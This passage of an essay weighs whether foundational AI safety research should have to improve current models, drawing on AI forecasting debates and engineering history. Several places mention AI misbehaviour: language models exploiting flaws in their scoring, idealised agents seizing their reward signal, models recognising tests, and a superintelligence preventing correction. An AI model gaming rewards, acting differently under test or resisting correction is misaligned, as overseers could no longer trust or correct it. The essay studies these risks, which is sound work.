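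The historical record mostly supports Greenblatt. Byrnes concedes that valuable technologies rarely appear in one sudden breakthrough that someone could have made years earlier. His exceptions are wheels on suitcases, a newly shaped baseball bat, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. Only nuclear chain reactions had consequences close to the scale he has in mind, and they needed decades of new physics first. He relies more on the cortex, which is proof that another powerful learning algorithm is possible but not evidence of how quickly people could get from a partial understanding of it to a complete one.

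### How new a new paradigm must be

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Scott Alexander asks how much of today's AI a new paradigm would have to replace. He arranges the field's main discoveries as a family tree. Neural networks date from the 1950s, modern deep learning from about 2010, the transformer from 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback from 2022, and models that reason at length before answering from 2024. A new paradigm could branch off at any of these points. Alexander thinks later AI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is a neural network, and probably deep learning. Even Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models, thinks the first human-level AI may come from deep learning.

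Alexander then estimates how soon a new branch might appear. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted for a certain time will probably last about as long again. If *a* years have passed since the last advance of a given size, his figures fit a chance of

*t* / (*a* + *t*)

that another arrives within *t* years. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so there is an even chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as important as deep learning, which was sixteen years old, the same figures are sixteen years and about five. Alexander expects the real wait to be shorter, because the number of AI researchers has grown enormously and AI is starting to help them.

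The rule is crude, since it uses only the age of a single past discovery. It also implies a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for another advance like the transformer. But the estimate is good enough to support Alexander's point that people can't dismiss the danger just because language models might need replacing. He adds that companies have little reason to risk a new paradigm while language models keep improving. If the models stop improving, he says, companies will try the proposals they already have, and progress will resume where it left off.

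If the next paradigm is another kind of deep network, much current research should apply to it, which favours a performance gate. But the alternatives that companies would turn to have not yet beaten language models at anything important. If the gate bars work on their safety until they do, that work will start when companies are already switching.

### What language models had done by late 2026

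Whether a new paradigm is needed depends on how capable language models can become. In 2025 Byrnes wrote that they would never reach superintelligence, whatever training or tools their developers added. He expected them to remain a convenience for researchers, like a search engine or a code editor, rather than become researchers themselves. He predicted that even 25 years later, no group of them would be able to found a company and build it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help. He acknowledged that he could be wrong and expected the question to be settled quite soon.

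He used the Riemann hypothesis to explain how a simple idea could stay hidden for so long, and this example can now be checked. The hypothesis, stated in 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. A million-dollar prize and the prospect of lasting fame had not produced a proof, and he doubted that billions of dollars would necessarily have done so. He also suggested that a proof might be hard to find even if it was not complicated.

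On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its main library certified the proof the next day. Alpöge had steered the work toward a promising approach, and Claude then made advances that went beyond his knowledge of some of the mathematics.

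Part of Byrnes's example survives. A proof was possible all along, and for 167 years nobody found it. The case gives little support to his idea that the missing insight may be simple, though, because the first proof is enormous and a rival draft written without AI runs to 900 pages. (A much shorter proof could still turn up, since nobody yet fully understands this one.)

The proof is strong evidence against his view of what language models can do. A search engine doesn't outpace an expert in the expert's own field, and a system that couldn't go far beyond existing human knowledge should not have solved this problem. The proof was also one of several successes. Understanding AI describes how OpenAI's models settled a well-known conjecture in geometry in May, solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September, and produced 706 significant results at once in October. Hindustan Times' *AI may have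 solved the most important problem in mathematics* adds that another OpenAI result that month, an important step toward the Riemann hypothesis, had already shocked the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating.

The change was fast. A commenter on Byrnes's essay who works a lot with mathematics had reported that OpenAI's o3 model gave a false proof more than 95% of the time when asked to prove anything nontrivial. Skilled forecasters had given only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems by the end of 2026.

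Byrnes can still defend his other predictions. Mathematics is unusual because a computer can check the answers, so a model can learn from its own attempts without a person judging them. Nothing comparable exists for running a company. *Understanding AI* also raises the possibility that the ability behind the proof doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming. But it has become more likely that the first transformative AI will be descended from language models, or that language models will help to invent whatever replaces them. Either would make research on current systems more valuable.

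Byrnes considered the second possibility and said he might not care about it, because the danger he has in mind comes after the paradigm changes. He may be right about the danger, but he overlooks a way to reduce it. If language models do much of the work of designing their successors, their honesty about that work matters a great deal.

### What would carry over

Transformative AI might not be a language model. It might, for example, store what it learns in a growing memory instead of in its network, or combine a neural network with hand-written symbolic rules. Some research on language models would still apply directly to such a system, as long as people can train it and it is not yet vastly more capable than they are.

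| Research on language models | Prospects with a different kind of AI |
|---|---|
| Tests of behaviour, such as whether a system deceives its users | Good, because the tests need only the system's actions |
| Experimental designs, such as training a hidden goal into a model and asking other researchers to find it | Good, because researchers can repeat the experiment on the new system |
| Splitting internal activity into rarely active components | Fair, because any system with broad knowledge should need only a little of it for each task |
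| Reading the chain of thought | Poor, because the new system may not reason in words |

In the more promising cases, the method of investigation carries over to future systems but the finding does not. Researchers could reuse a test for sycophancy on a new kind of AI, but they could not assume that a good score still predicted good behaviour elsewhere, because the new system might generalise differently from its training or be better at recognising tests. This is a problem for a rule requiring results on current systems. Such a rule rewards improvements to current models, which may not carry over, whereas a well-designed experiment could be valuable later even if it improved nothing when researchers first ran it.

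Researchers also need time to repeat experiments on a new system, after it becomes capable enough to be worth testing but before it becomes too powerful to control. Byrnes expects this period to last between zero and two years. Greenblatt estimates that a comparable period would last six months to a few years, with some chance of a decade. Two years would be long enough to rerun most of today's important experiments and act on the results, but if researchers had only a few weeks, they would have to rely on what they had understood beforehand.

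Current models could also help indirectly, by monitoring a new system or by doing safety research on it. People who only want to make AI more capable could use the same help, so the net benefit is uncertain. Byrnes is pessimistic about safety research by AI because an AI that doesn't share human goals will at best try to impress the people who judge its work, and people have often been impressed by mistaken ideas about alignment.

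The Riemann proof shows where this worry applies. Mathematicians could accept the proof within a day, before anyone had understood it, because independent programs checked every step. An AI could prove a theorem like that of Lechner and colleagues, and a computer could check it the same way. But no program can check whether the theorem's assumptions will be true of a system that doesn't exist yet. People will have to judge that, and they will do it better if they already have a good theory of how such systems behave. This is a reason to do foundational research now, even if AI will soon do most of the mathematics.

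### Principles that outlast a paradigm

Foundational researchers can prepare for an unknown paradigm by looking for principles general enough to survive the change. One such principle comes from Emmy Noether, who proved in 1918 that every symmetry in the laws of physics implies a conserved quantity. If the laws stay the same over time, for instance, energy is conserved. Her proof covered classical physics and did not carry over when quantum mechanics replaced it, but the principle did, and it helped physicists work out what the new theory had to look like.

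The advice is hard to follow because nobody can be sure in advance which principles will last. Chris Olah's team, for example, spent years working out how neural networks recognise images, then had to study language models when the field shifted to them. To some observers, the team seemed to start again almost from nothing. Others think its quick progress on language models shows that its main ideas carried over, such as the claim that networks contain small circuits with identifiable jobs. Researchers can at least test whether an idea holds for two very different kinds of existing network, which doesn't require making either network perform better.

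Google DeepMind's interpretability team argues that anyone who expects AGI to be fundamentally different from current systems should be less enthusiastic about nearly all experimental safety research, not just the team's own. The team expects current models to be a good guide to AGI if it arrives soon, and it expects researchers who always study the most advanced systems to adapt if the paradigm changes later.

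The team accepts that more foundational work on deep learning may look better to people who expect a big change. But it finds it hard to predict what will transfer, and says that much current interpretability research transfers poorly. It suggests topics that have stayed relevant for years across different kinds of network. Even that is an imperfect guide, because less than a year later Cammarata's work called into question one of the team's examples, superposition, which is the idea that networks pack many concepts into the same neurons.

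Studying the most advanced systems is a sensible strategy if a new paradigm becomes prominent well before it becomes dangerous. It fails in the scenario Byrnes describes, where the new approach stays niche until shortly before superintelligence. The team has already run into this difficulty. It considers it extremely important to detect deception in models that would reason in lists of numbers instead of words, but it is too unsure what those models will look like to study the problem productively. That uncertainty is a good reason for an experimental team to wait, but a theorist could still ask what any method of detecting deception would need to assume.

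### Whether a missing gain means research is harmless

A researcher who judges an idea safe to publish because it doesn't improve performance on current systems is also assuming that early results predict later ones. But neural machine translation trailed rival methods for years before it succeeded, and a dangerous idea could do the same. The lack of an early gain is therefore weak evidence that research is harmless, just as it is weak evidence that research is useless.

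A cautious researcher learns almost nothing about whether a paper is dangerous from the fact that it shows no gain today. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 papers on learning algorithms are dangerous and that, as in the invented example at the start, 30% of the dangerous papers and 10% of the others show a gain. Of the 8,998 papers that show no gain, 7 are dangerous. That is 0.078%, compared with 0.1% of all the papers. Mistakes are also harder to undo in publishing than in funding, because a funder who wrongly rejects a project can support it the following year, but nobody can withdraw an idea that others have read.

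Byrnes believes this danger is real. In his view, progress toward AGI depends mainly on researchers who experiment with toy models and publish their papers and code online. Nearly everyone he can think of who is trying to develop a more powerful replacement for language models describes the work in terms that suggest safety, such as "controllability", "robustness", "adaptability" or even "interpretability". They can also win sympathy from people who campaign against language models by saying they dislike them too. Byrnes thinks these researchers are generally sincere but mistaken, and expects them to convince themselves, their colleagues and regulators. Without impressive results, their work could pass as harmless under a rule based only on gains, and the safety label would make it look even better.

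This worry is hard to act on because it has no obvious limit. If a paper can be dangerous without improving anything, nearly any paper about learning might be. In the invented example, stopping the 7 dangerous papers that improved nothing would mean holding back 8,991 harmless ones. The worry would also extend to neuroscience, since Byrnes expects AI developers to draw on its 100,000 papers, and to his own safety research, which also aims to understand the brain.

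Caution of this kind also makes claims harder to check. Greenblatt acknowledged that Byrnes might be unable to argue fully for his views because the details could help someone build the dangerous system. Another commenter, who had worked on detailed models of the cortex, chose not to ask Byrnes for his reasoning because of the same risk. Byrnes says he does not want to persuade people racing toward superintelligence that they are using the wrong method. These choices are understandable, but they leave outsiders with little way to test the estimate of 0 to 30 person-years, on which much of his argument depends.

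Byrnes doesn't propose to police such research. He thinks governments are so unlikely to regulate toy models that the idea isn't worth discussing, and he recalls that the United States once restricted the export of an algorithm, failed to stop it spreading, and lost in court. A volunteer for the campaign group PauseAI was more hopeful, arguing in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1* that building ever more capable and general AI should be illegal under any paradigm unless the developer can make a strong case that it is safe. But the volunteer agreed that restricting research would be much harder and would start with the largest companies, which would leave toy models unregulated.

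Researchers who decide for themselves what to publish can ask what would happen if their idea worked as well as they hope, which is a better test than looking for a gain. A theorem about how human error affects AI debates would probably lead people to supervise AI more carefully, while a complete theory of how the cortex learns could enable thousands of groups to build superintelligence. This test would limit caution to a manageable number of papers, but it relies on researchers to judge their own work, and the people who worry Byrnes most already believe that their work makes AI safer.

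## What engineering history shows

Nobody can yet check whether a piece of foundational AI safety research will help with later systems. With older technologies, people can look back and see which early work mattered, so both sides of this debate have borrowed arguments from engineering.

### Rockets, chess and aeroplanes

The best-known analogy comes from *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), a dialogue by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. In its imaginary world, people have built aircraft and simple rockets by trial and error but have never discovered calculus or Newton's laws. Beth, a mathematician, studies how a cannonball might circle the Earth forever. Alfonso would rather build a spaceplane, point it at the Moon and correct its course on the way. Beth answers that steering fins may stop working high up, and that his plan is too vague for anyone to find the flaw in it. She thinks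 that if she could prove a simplified rocket would reach the Moon through a perfect vacuum, engineers might get a real one there by adding steering jets, though she doesn't expect a theorem to guarantee a landing.

Yudkowsky wants to show that theory about a simplified case can be necessary long before it improves any vehicle. An earlier essay, MIRI's *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, distinguishes this work from getting a rocket safely off the ground and from choosing where to land. Beth also makes a stronger claim about space rocketry, which she expects to be unusually hard. She says a plan has roughly no chance unless someone can argue rigorously that it should work in principle. The claim is false of engineering in general, since people built good steam engines for a century without any such argument.

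MIRI also appeals to the history of computer chess. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) explained that a machine could in principle play perfectly by following every line of play to the end and working backwards. With about 30 legal moves at each turn, one move by each player gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a 40-move game gives 10¹²⁰. Shannon wrote that a machine checking a million lines a second would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move, though his figures give about 10¹⁰⁶. MIRI counts forty-six years from this paper to Deep Blue, which beat the world champion. Deep Blue did not search the whole game either, but it used concepts from the perfect method, such as the tree of possible moves. MIRI concludes that people who can't yet say how they would solve a problem with unlimited computing power probably aren't ready to write a practical program.

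This leaves out most of what Shannon did. He mentioned perfect play in order to set it aside, and spent the bulk of the paper on a machine that would play tolerably well. It would look a few moves ahead, assume that the opponent always chose the best reply, and score the resulting positions with a formula that includes the terms

9(*Q* − *Q*′) + 5(*R* − *R*′) + 3(*B* − *B*′ + *N* − *N*′) + (*P* − *P*′),

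where the letters count each side's queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. So the paper is a good precedent for theory that comes with a rough plan for a working device. It is a weaker precedent for theory that has no such plan.

The contrast between air and space travel comes from a 2026 interview with Steven Byrnes, who expects brain-like AI to replace language models. The interviewer, Liron of the podcast Doom Debates, compared today's AI to aeroplanes, which fly very well but only in air, and the next kind of AI to rockets. Byrnes agreed and added that inventing a heat-resistant tile for spacecraft doesn't improve aeroplanes. He thinks people dismiss research on new learning algorithms because it likewise doesn't improve language models.

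If Byrnes is right about the next kind of AI, requiring results on current systems would reject the equivalent of the heat tile. But work on aeroplanes helped people reach space. The aircraft makers Boeing, North American Aviation and Douglas each built a stage of the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon, and NASA grew out of an aeronautics agency. Research on current systems could likewise train the people and build the laboratories that a new paradigm needs, even if none of its results carry over.

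### Three questions for each case

Historical analogies are easy to distort, so it helps to ask the same three questions about each case. Did theory or a working device come first? Would the work have passed a performance gate, a requirement to show a measurable gain on the devices of the day? Could people see failures and repair them?

| Case | What came first | Would a gate have passed it? | Failures |
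|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine, from about 1712 | Working engines | Yes, repeatedly | Visible and repairable, though burst boilers killed people |
| Carnot's theory of heat engines, 1824 | Working engines | No | Errors on paper, which others later corrected |
| Shannon's chess paper, 1950 | Theory | No, as there was no program to improve | Lost games |
| Rocket equation, 1903 | Theory | No | Visible and often repairable, but expensive and sometimes fatal |
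| Wright brothers' wind tunnel, 1901 | Gliders built from faulty tables | Not until the next year's glider | Harmless in the tunnel |
| Langley's aircraft, 1896–1903 | Flying models | Yes | Visible, but his money ran out |
| Tacoma Narrows Bridge, 1940 | Successful bridges and a partial theory | Yes, as it was slimmer and cheaper | Visible for months, but nobody repaired it in time |

### Steam engines before and after Carnot

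Thomas Newcomen built the first commercially successful piston steam engine around 1712, according to CCCOnline's *Steam Power*. He had some help from science, because the piston was Denis Papin's idea, and Papin had worked with the physicists Christiaan Huygens and Robert Boyle. But nobody had a theory of how much work heat could do, so engineers improved the engine by measuring it. Merchants and Mechanics' *The Steam Engine* (2018) describes how John Smeaton tuned every component between 1769 and 1772, cutting the coal burned per horsepower-hour from 30 pounds to 17.6. James Watt then added a separate chamber for condensing the steam, so the main cylinder could stay hot.

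Mine owners compared engines by their "duty", the pounds of water an engine could raise one foot on a bushel of coal. *A treatise on the cornish pumping engine (Appendix G)* gives 7,037,800 for the older engines and credits Smeaton with 40 or 50% more. Another page of the treatise, *The Cornish Pumping Engine*, gives an average of 19,569,000 for seventeen of Watt's engines in 1793. A bushel weighed roughly 90 pounds, and burning it released about a billion foot-pounds of heat, so duty also measures how much of the heat became work.

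| Engine | Duty, in millions | Coal needed to match one bushel in Watt's engine | Share of heat turned into work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older atmospheric engine | 7.0 | 2.8 bushels | 0.7% |
| Smeaton's improved engine | About 10 | About 1.9 bushels | About 1% |
| Watt's engine, 1793 | 19.6 | 1 bushel | About 2% |

A performance gate would rightly have passed both men's work. Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton worked under something like one, since their pay depended on how far each engine beat an agreed standard. They based that standard on older engines without Smeaton's improvements, which later led to complaints. Watt's engine saved about 1.8 bushels of coal for every bushel it burned when compared with the older engines, but about 0.9 when compared with Smeaton's. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had the same problem in mind when it told researchers to compare new methods with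 the best simple alternative.

Theory could also do harm in these years. Technics History's *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* (2023) describes a mistake by Arthur Woolf, who built an engine that used its steam twice. Woolf believed that steam at twenty pounds per square inch would expand to twenty times its volume before it fell to atmospheric pressure. At a constant temperature, the true figure is less than two and a half, even if the twenty pounds are on top of atmospheric pressure. A simple measurement would have prevented the mistake.

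By 1824 steam engines were draining mines and driving ships, but Sadi Carnot, a French military engineer, wrote in *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire* that people were trying to improve them "almost by chance". He wanted to know whether there was a limit to the work an engine could get from heat, and whether air or alcohol vapour might work better than steam. He looked for principles that would hold for any heat engine, whatever its mechanism.

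He imagined an ideal engine that could also run backwards, using up work to carry heat from a cold body to a hot one. Suppose that some other engine got more work than this from the same heat passing between the same two temperatures. Part of that work could drive the ideal engine in reverse and put all the heat back where it started. The rest would be free, and the two engines together would be a perpetual motion machine. Since that is impossible, no engine can beat the ideal one, and the limit depends only on the two temperatures. In its modern form, the largest share of heat that an engine can turn into work is

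1 − *T*(cold) / *T*(hot),

with temperatures measured from absolute zero.

For steam at 100°C and a condenser at 40°C, the Carnot limit on efficiency is 1 − 313/373, or 16%. Watt's engines, at about 2%, were far below it. Duty figures could not have shown this, or that hotter steam would raise the limit (to 31% at 180°C) while changing the fluid would not.

Carnot's book would have failed a requirement to improve the performance of existing engines. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Nicolas Leonard Sadi Carnot* (2008), engineers already knew his practical advice, such as letting the steam expand over a wide range of temperatures. A favourable review read to the French Academy of Sciences discussed the applications but not the original reasoning. Apart from reviews and obituaries, people mentioned the book only twice in the next ten years. Émile Clapeyron restated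 the argument in 1834, William Thomson took it up in 1848, and in 1850 Rudolf Clausius corrected the proof, which had treated heat as an indestructible fluid. Carnot's theorem became the second law of thermodynamics.

The lack of a practical gain may explain why engineers ignored Carnot, but physicists ignored him too, perhaps because he relied on an experimental law that others disproved in 1827. At first, steam engines improved with hardly any help from his theory. Cornish engineers published regular reports of their engines' duty (the work done per bushel of coal) from 1811, and the average roughly tripled by the 1840s.

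Carnot's theory proved useful later, when Rudolf Diesel set out to build an engine that followed Carnot's ideal cycle. Scientific American's *Rudolf Diesel and his Rational Engine* recounts that he failed, but the engine he built went on to power most heavy transport. His first test, in August 1893, was unsuccessful, and DieselNet's *Early History of the Diesel Engine* reports that it took until February 1897 to demonstrate an efficiency of 26.2%. An engine running between 100°C and 40°C could not have reached that efficiency, however well it was tuned. An investor who insisted on a gain in 1893 would have stopped the project, but the Augsburg company that housed it kept it going until 1897.

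### Rockets before they could fly far

In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published the equation that governs every rocket. A rocket of mass *m* that throws a small mass *dm* backwards at speed *v*ₑ gains speed *v*ₑ *dm*/*m*. Adding up these gains while the mass falls from *m*₀ to *m*₁ gives a total of

Δ*v* = *v*ₑ ln(*m*₀/*m*₁).

Reaching an orbit close to the Earth takes a speed of about 8 km/s, ignoring air resistance and the pull of gravity on the way up. Gunpowder gives an exhaust speed of roughly 1 km/s, so putting one tonne into orbit would take a rocket weighing *e*⁸ tonnes, or nearly 3,000, at take-off. Hydrogen burning in oxygen can exceed 4 km/s, and at that speed the rocket would weigh *e*² tonnes, or about 7.4. The rocket equation showed that improving gunpowder rockets would never get anyone into space and that the fuel had to change, though it improved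 no rocket then in use.

Robert Goddard flew the first liquid-fuel rocket in March 1926. It rose 41 feet and stayed up for about two and a half seconds. Armies had been firing gunpowder rockets a mile or more since the early 1800s. A requirement to show results on current systems would therefore have rejected the first working liquid-fuel rocket as well as Tsiolkovsky's theory. Tsiolkovsky's article didn't lead to the flight, though, because Goddard had worked out the rocket equation himself.

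Building rockets also took more than theory. The essay *an extended rocket alignment analogy* criticizes Yudkowsky's story for making the engineering look too easy. Chemists had to find fuels powerful enough to lift a rocket and stable enough not to destroy it, partly by dangerous trial and error. One promising ingredient tended to explode and blow off people's fingers. Fuels that carried their own oxygen in the same molecule sometimes blew up without warning, and researchers mostly gave up on them. Engineers also had to invent materials for parts that would get as hot as 1,650°C.

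The same essay points out that research with no stated connection to spaceflight can still contribute to it. Chemists in the 19th century worked out how to liquefy gases such as oxygen and hydrogen, and Tsiolkovsky proposed the liquids as rocket fuels shortly afterwards. It would have been a mistake to tell those chemists to work on reaching the Moon instead.

### The Wrights and Langley

In 1901 the second glider built by Wilbur and Orville Wright produced much less lift than published tables had led them to expect. Engineers of the time calculated lift as

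*L* = *k* × *S* × *V*² × *C*,

where *S* is the wing's area, *V* the speed of the air, *C* a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle, and *k* a constant named after the same Smeaton who tuned steam engines. The accepted value of *k* was 0.005. The Wrights concluded from their own measurements that it was about 0.0033, which meant that everyone had been overestimating lift by half.

That autumn they built a wooden wind tunnel about six feet long and tested up to 200 model wings, each a few inches across. Their instrument balanced the lift on a wing against the push of the same wind on flat plates, so the air speed and the disputed constant cancelled out. This let them compare wing shapes directly, which was impossible on a glider in gusty wind.

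The Wright brothers' wind tunnel measurements did not improve any aircraft in 1901. A strict requirement to show results on existing aircraft would have sent the brothers back to adjusting their glider, whose poor flights showed that something was wrong but not what. (Tests of sparse autoencoders on practical tasks had the same limitation, in that they didn't show what was wrong.) The glider they designed from the new data flew well in 1902, and they made the first controlled flights with an engine on 17 December 1903. Their tunnel is a precedent for experiments on small, purpose-built models, which can be rigorous without improving anything in use.

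Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had far better results to show in the 1890s. His uncrewed steam-powered models, about 14 feet across, flew more than half a mile in May 1896 and almost a mile that November. The US War Department gave him $50,000 to build an aircraft that could carry a person. The aircraft fell into the Potomac River on 7 October 1903 and again on 8 December, nine days before the Wrights flew.

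Size was part of the problem. When a design is scaled up, its weight grows with the cube of its length but its wing area only with the square, so a copy four times as long has to carry four times as much weight on each square foot of wing. Langley's team saved weight where it could, which left the frame flimsy, and historians still disagree about whether the frame or the launching catapult was to blame for the failure. A model only has to fly in a steady path, so the model flights hadn't tested whether a pilot could control the aircraft, a problem the Wrights had spent years on.

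Based on the evidence available in 1898, a funder who required demonstrated performance would have chosen Langley, as the War Department did. His project failed, making this an expensive false acceptance. But Langley never tested the full-size machine as a glider before putting an engine and a pilot in it, so his failure doesn't show that testing was a bad idea.

### The Tacoma Narrows Bridge

The bridge at Tacoma, Washington, failed even though its designers had both theory and experience. Over the previous decades, a mathematical theory of how cables share the load had let engineers build longer, lighter and cheaper suspension bridges, and those bridges stood. Leon Moisseiff, a leading expert on the theory, gave the Tacoma bridge a deck only 8 feet deep for a main span of 2,800 feet, a ratio of 1 to 350. The Golden Gate Bridge, finished three years earlier, has a ratio of 1 to 168. Tacoma's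 slim design saved millions of dollars.

His calculations treated wind as a steady sideways push. They left out how a light, flexible deck can draw energy from the wind as it moves, making each movement larger than the last. Wind had wrecked several suspension bridges in the 19th century, but the heavier decks of later bridges hid the problem, and designers stopped worrying about it. On 7 November 1940, four months after the bridge opened, its deck twisted itself apart in a wind of about 40 miles an hour.

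The deck of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge heaved so much during construction that workers nicknamed it Galloping Gertie. Engineers tried to steady it with cables and shock absorbers, but failed. F. B. Farquharson of the University of Washington had been testing scale models, and had just suggested cutting holes in the sides of the deck or fitting curved panels to deflect the wind. The bridge collapsed within days, though no people died. Engineers tested the design of a stiffer replacement in a wind tunnel, and it opened in 1950.

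In this case, each successful bridge made the next, slimmer one look safe, while designers were gradually removing the stiffness that had protected the earlier ones. Safety methods that have worked on every AI model so far could fail in a similar way. For example, a safety test might work only because models are not yet good enough at recognising tests.

### Objections to arguing from these cases

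Advocates can always find a historical case that supports their position. MIRI claims that people have a reasonably good record of laying theoretical foundations decades in advance when they put in enough effort. It cites Alan Turing and Alonzo Church on computing, Andrey Kolmogorov on probability, and Shannon on chess. In *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Luke Muehlhauser and Bill Hibbard add scientists who studied spaceflight before the first satellite and researchers who design algorithms for quantum computers that nobody can build yet.

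Nearly all of these are successes, so the list has the same flaw as the list of neglected ideas in machine learning. Able mathematicians worked for about twenty years on Lord Kelvin's theory that atoms are knotted whirlpools in an invisible fluid, and the theory was wrong. A failure also can't refute MIRI's claim, because the claim is conditional on "enough effort" and anyone can say afterward that the effort was too small.

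Muehlhauser and Hibbard's better argument is that testing can examine only particular systems that already exist. They describe a 2011 proof by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau that several kinds of idealised agent, built to maximise a reward, would take control of the signal that delivers it. Language models now do something related but milder when they exploit flaws in their scoring. Ring and Orseau identified a kind of failure before there were systems capable enough to show it, but that doesn't establish that their proof helped anyone prevent it.

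A different objection is that rockets became reliable because engineers learned from so many failures. *The Rocket Alignment Problem, Part 2* (Zvi, 2023) discusses a SpaceX rocket that exploded before reaching orbit, damaging property but apparently hurting nobody. The company planned to repair the launch pad and try again. The first three launches of its earliest rocket, the Falcon 1, had also failed, and the fourth reached orbit in 2008. The engineers already knew Newton's laws, and theory narrowed down what could work, but they learned which valve or bracket was wrong from the failures.

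The strongest objection to Yudkowsky's analogy is that readers know how the story ends. Beth is right to study cannonballs because motion has a short, exact theory. Nobody knows whether intelligence has one. It may be more like the weather or the economy, where general principles exist but don't determine much in a particular case.

The real Newton was also better off than Beth's counterparts in AI. He had no spacecraft, but he could test his theory against decades of accurate observations of the Moon and planets. Carnot could look at working engines, and Turing had watched people calculate. Theorists of superintelligence can study people and current AI models, but it is uncertain how closely either resembles a superintelligence. This is a reason to connect foundational research to current systems where possible, but not a strong enough reason to require that the research improve them.

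### When there is no second attempt

MIRI responds to the record of exploding rockets by arguing that people may not be able to try again after some AI failures, because a system much more capable than they are might prevent them from correcting it. In that case, the history of repair is not reassuring, because people could still build another version after each device in the table failed.

Suppose, for illustration, that a new system has ten possible flaws, any one of which makes it fail, and that its builders have an independent 50% chance of finding each one in advance. On average, five flaws remain. If each failure reveals one of them, the builders succeed after about five failures. But if the first failure is final, their chance of success is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. To raise it to 90%, they would need about a 99% chance of finding each flaw in advance.

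MIRI illustrates the difficulty with a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used simulated evolution to design an electronic circuit that would produce a regular signal. One resulting circuit left out the usual components and used tracks on the board as a radio, amplifying a signal from a nearby computer. A test on a virtual circuit board would have missed this unless someone had thought to simulate radio waves. MIRI concludes that testing is essential but not enough, and that people also need to understand how the search for a solution works. The example supports the need for testing better than the need for theory, because Bird and Layzell discovered the radio by building the circuit, and it is not obvious that a better theory of simulated evolution would have predicted it.

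Apollo 11 put people on the Moon in July 1969, the first time anyone tried. NASA had already landed robots there, and earlier crews had rehearsed nearly every stage, with one flying the lander to within about 15 kilometres of the surface. Even so, three astronauts had died in a fire during a ground test in 1967. Engineers could divide the mission into parts and test each one because they had a theory that described how the parts would work together. Nobody can yet divide the behaviour of a superintelligent AI in this way. Foundational work might show how, which is a good reason to fund it.

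The organisations that build AI may also make mistakes that their best engineers would avoid. A commenter on *MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us* points out that brilliant people do foolish things under competitive pressure, so they might fail at even a fairly easy problem. The commenter writes that optimists sometimes picture themselves building a safe aircraft on the first try. Langley's team had money, talent and years to prepare, but its aircraft crashed into the river on both attempts.

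People disagree about how likely an irreversible AI failure is, and the history of bridges and steam engines can't settle the question. Someone who expects AI to go wrong gradually, in ways people can see and correct, has good reason to take the steam engine as a model.

### What the cases support together

Carnot's theorem and the rocket equation both mattered a great deal, but neither improved a device in use at the time. These examples are enough to refute the claim that valuable research always improves current systems, even though Cornish engineers managed without Carnot for decades and Goddard didn't need Tsiolkovsky's article. But a few memorable examples can't show how often requiring such improvements would reject valuable work.

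Langley's models and the bridges built before Tacoma show that a real, measured gain can mislead when a factor that was harmless at one scale becomes decisive at the next. A funder can ask in advance which factors might become decisive. For aircraft it was the load on each square foot of wing, and for bridges it was the stiffness of the deck. For AI it might be how well a model recognises tests, or how long it acts without supervision. Working out which factors matter is theoretical work that may not improve current systems.

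The same history also shows that theory can go wrong when nobody checks it. Woolf's law of steam was wrong, the accepted lift constant was wrong, and the theory behind the Tacoma bridge left out the force that destroyed it. Measurement exposed each error or could have, and the Wrights in their wind tunnel and Farquharson in his laboratory took their measurements before any working device improved. These cases support asking foundational researchers what observation or calculation could show they are wrong. That requirement would have let Carnot, Tsiolkovsky and the Wrights continue, and it might have stopped Woolf.

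## How one funder judged agent foundations research

In 2016, Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, reviewed MIRI's work on agent foundations without benchmark scores to rely on. This review is the best-documented attempt by a funder to judge foundational AI safety research.

### How the review worked

MIRI submitted four papers and one unpublished result from the previous 18 months. One paper extended a program for checking mathematical proofs so that it could reason about its own logic, which might matter if AI systems come to design and approve their successors. The rest dealt with logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about facts that follow from logic but that nobody has had time to work out, such as a distant digit of π.

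Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano, Christopher Olah and Jacob Steinhardt) read each paper. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student gave outside opinions. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and why it might matter. Staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

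Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection of papers that favoured newer staff, so the papers were not simply MIRI's best. It did this partly to learn what further hires might contribute and partly to avoid conflicts of interest over older work, some of which Christiano might have helped with.

The reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The main exception was the proof-checking paper. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the paper's outside reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. Together, the five pieces seemed comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers generally doubted that solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial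 for safety. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 instead.

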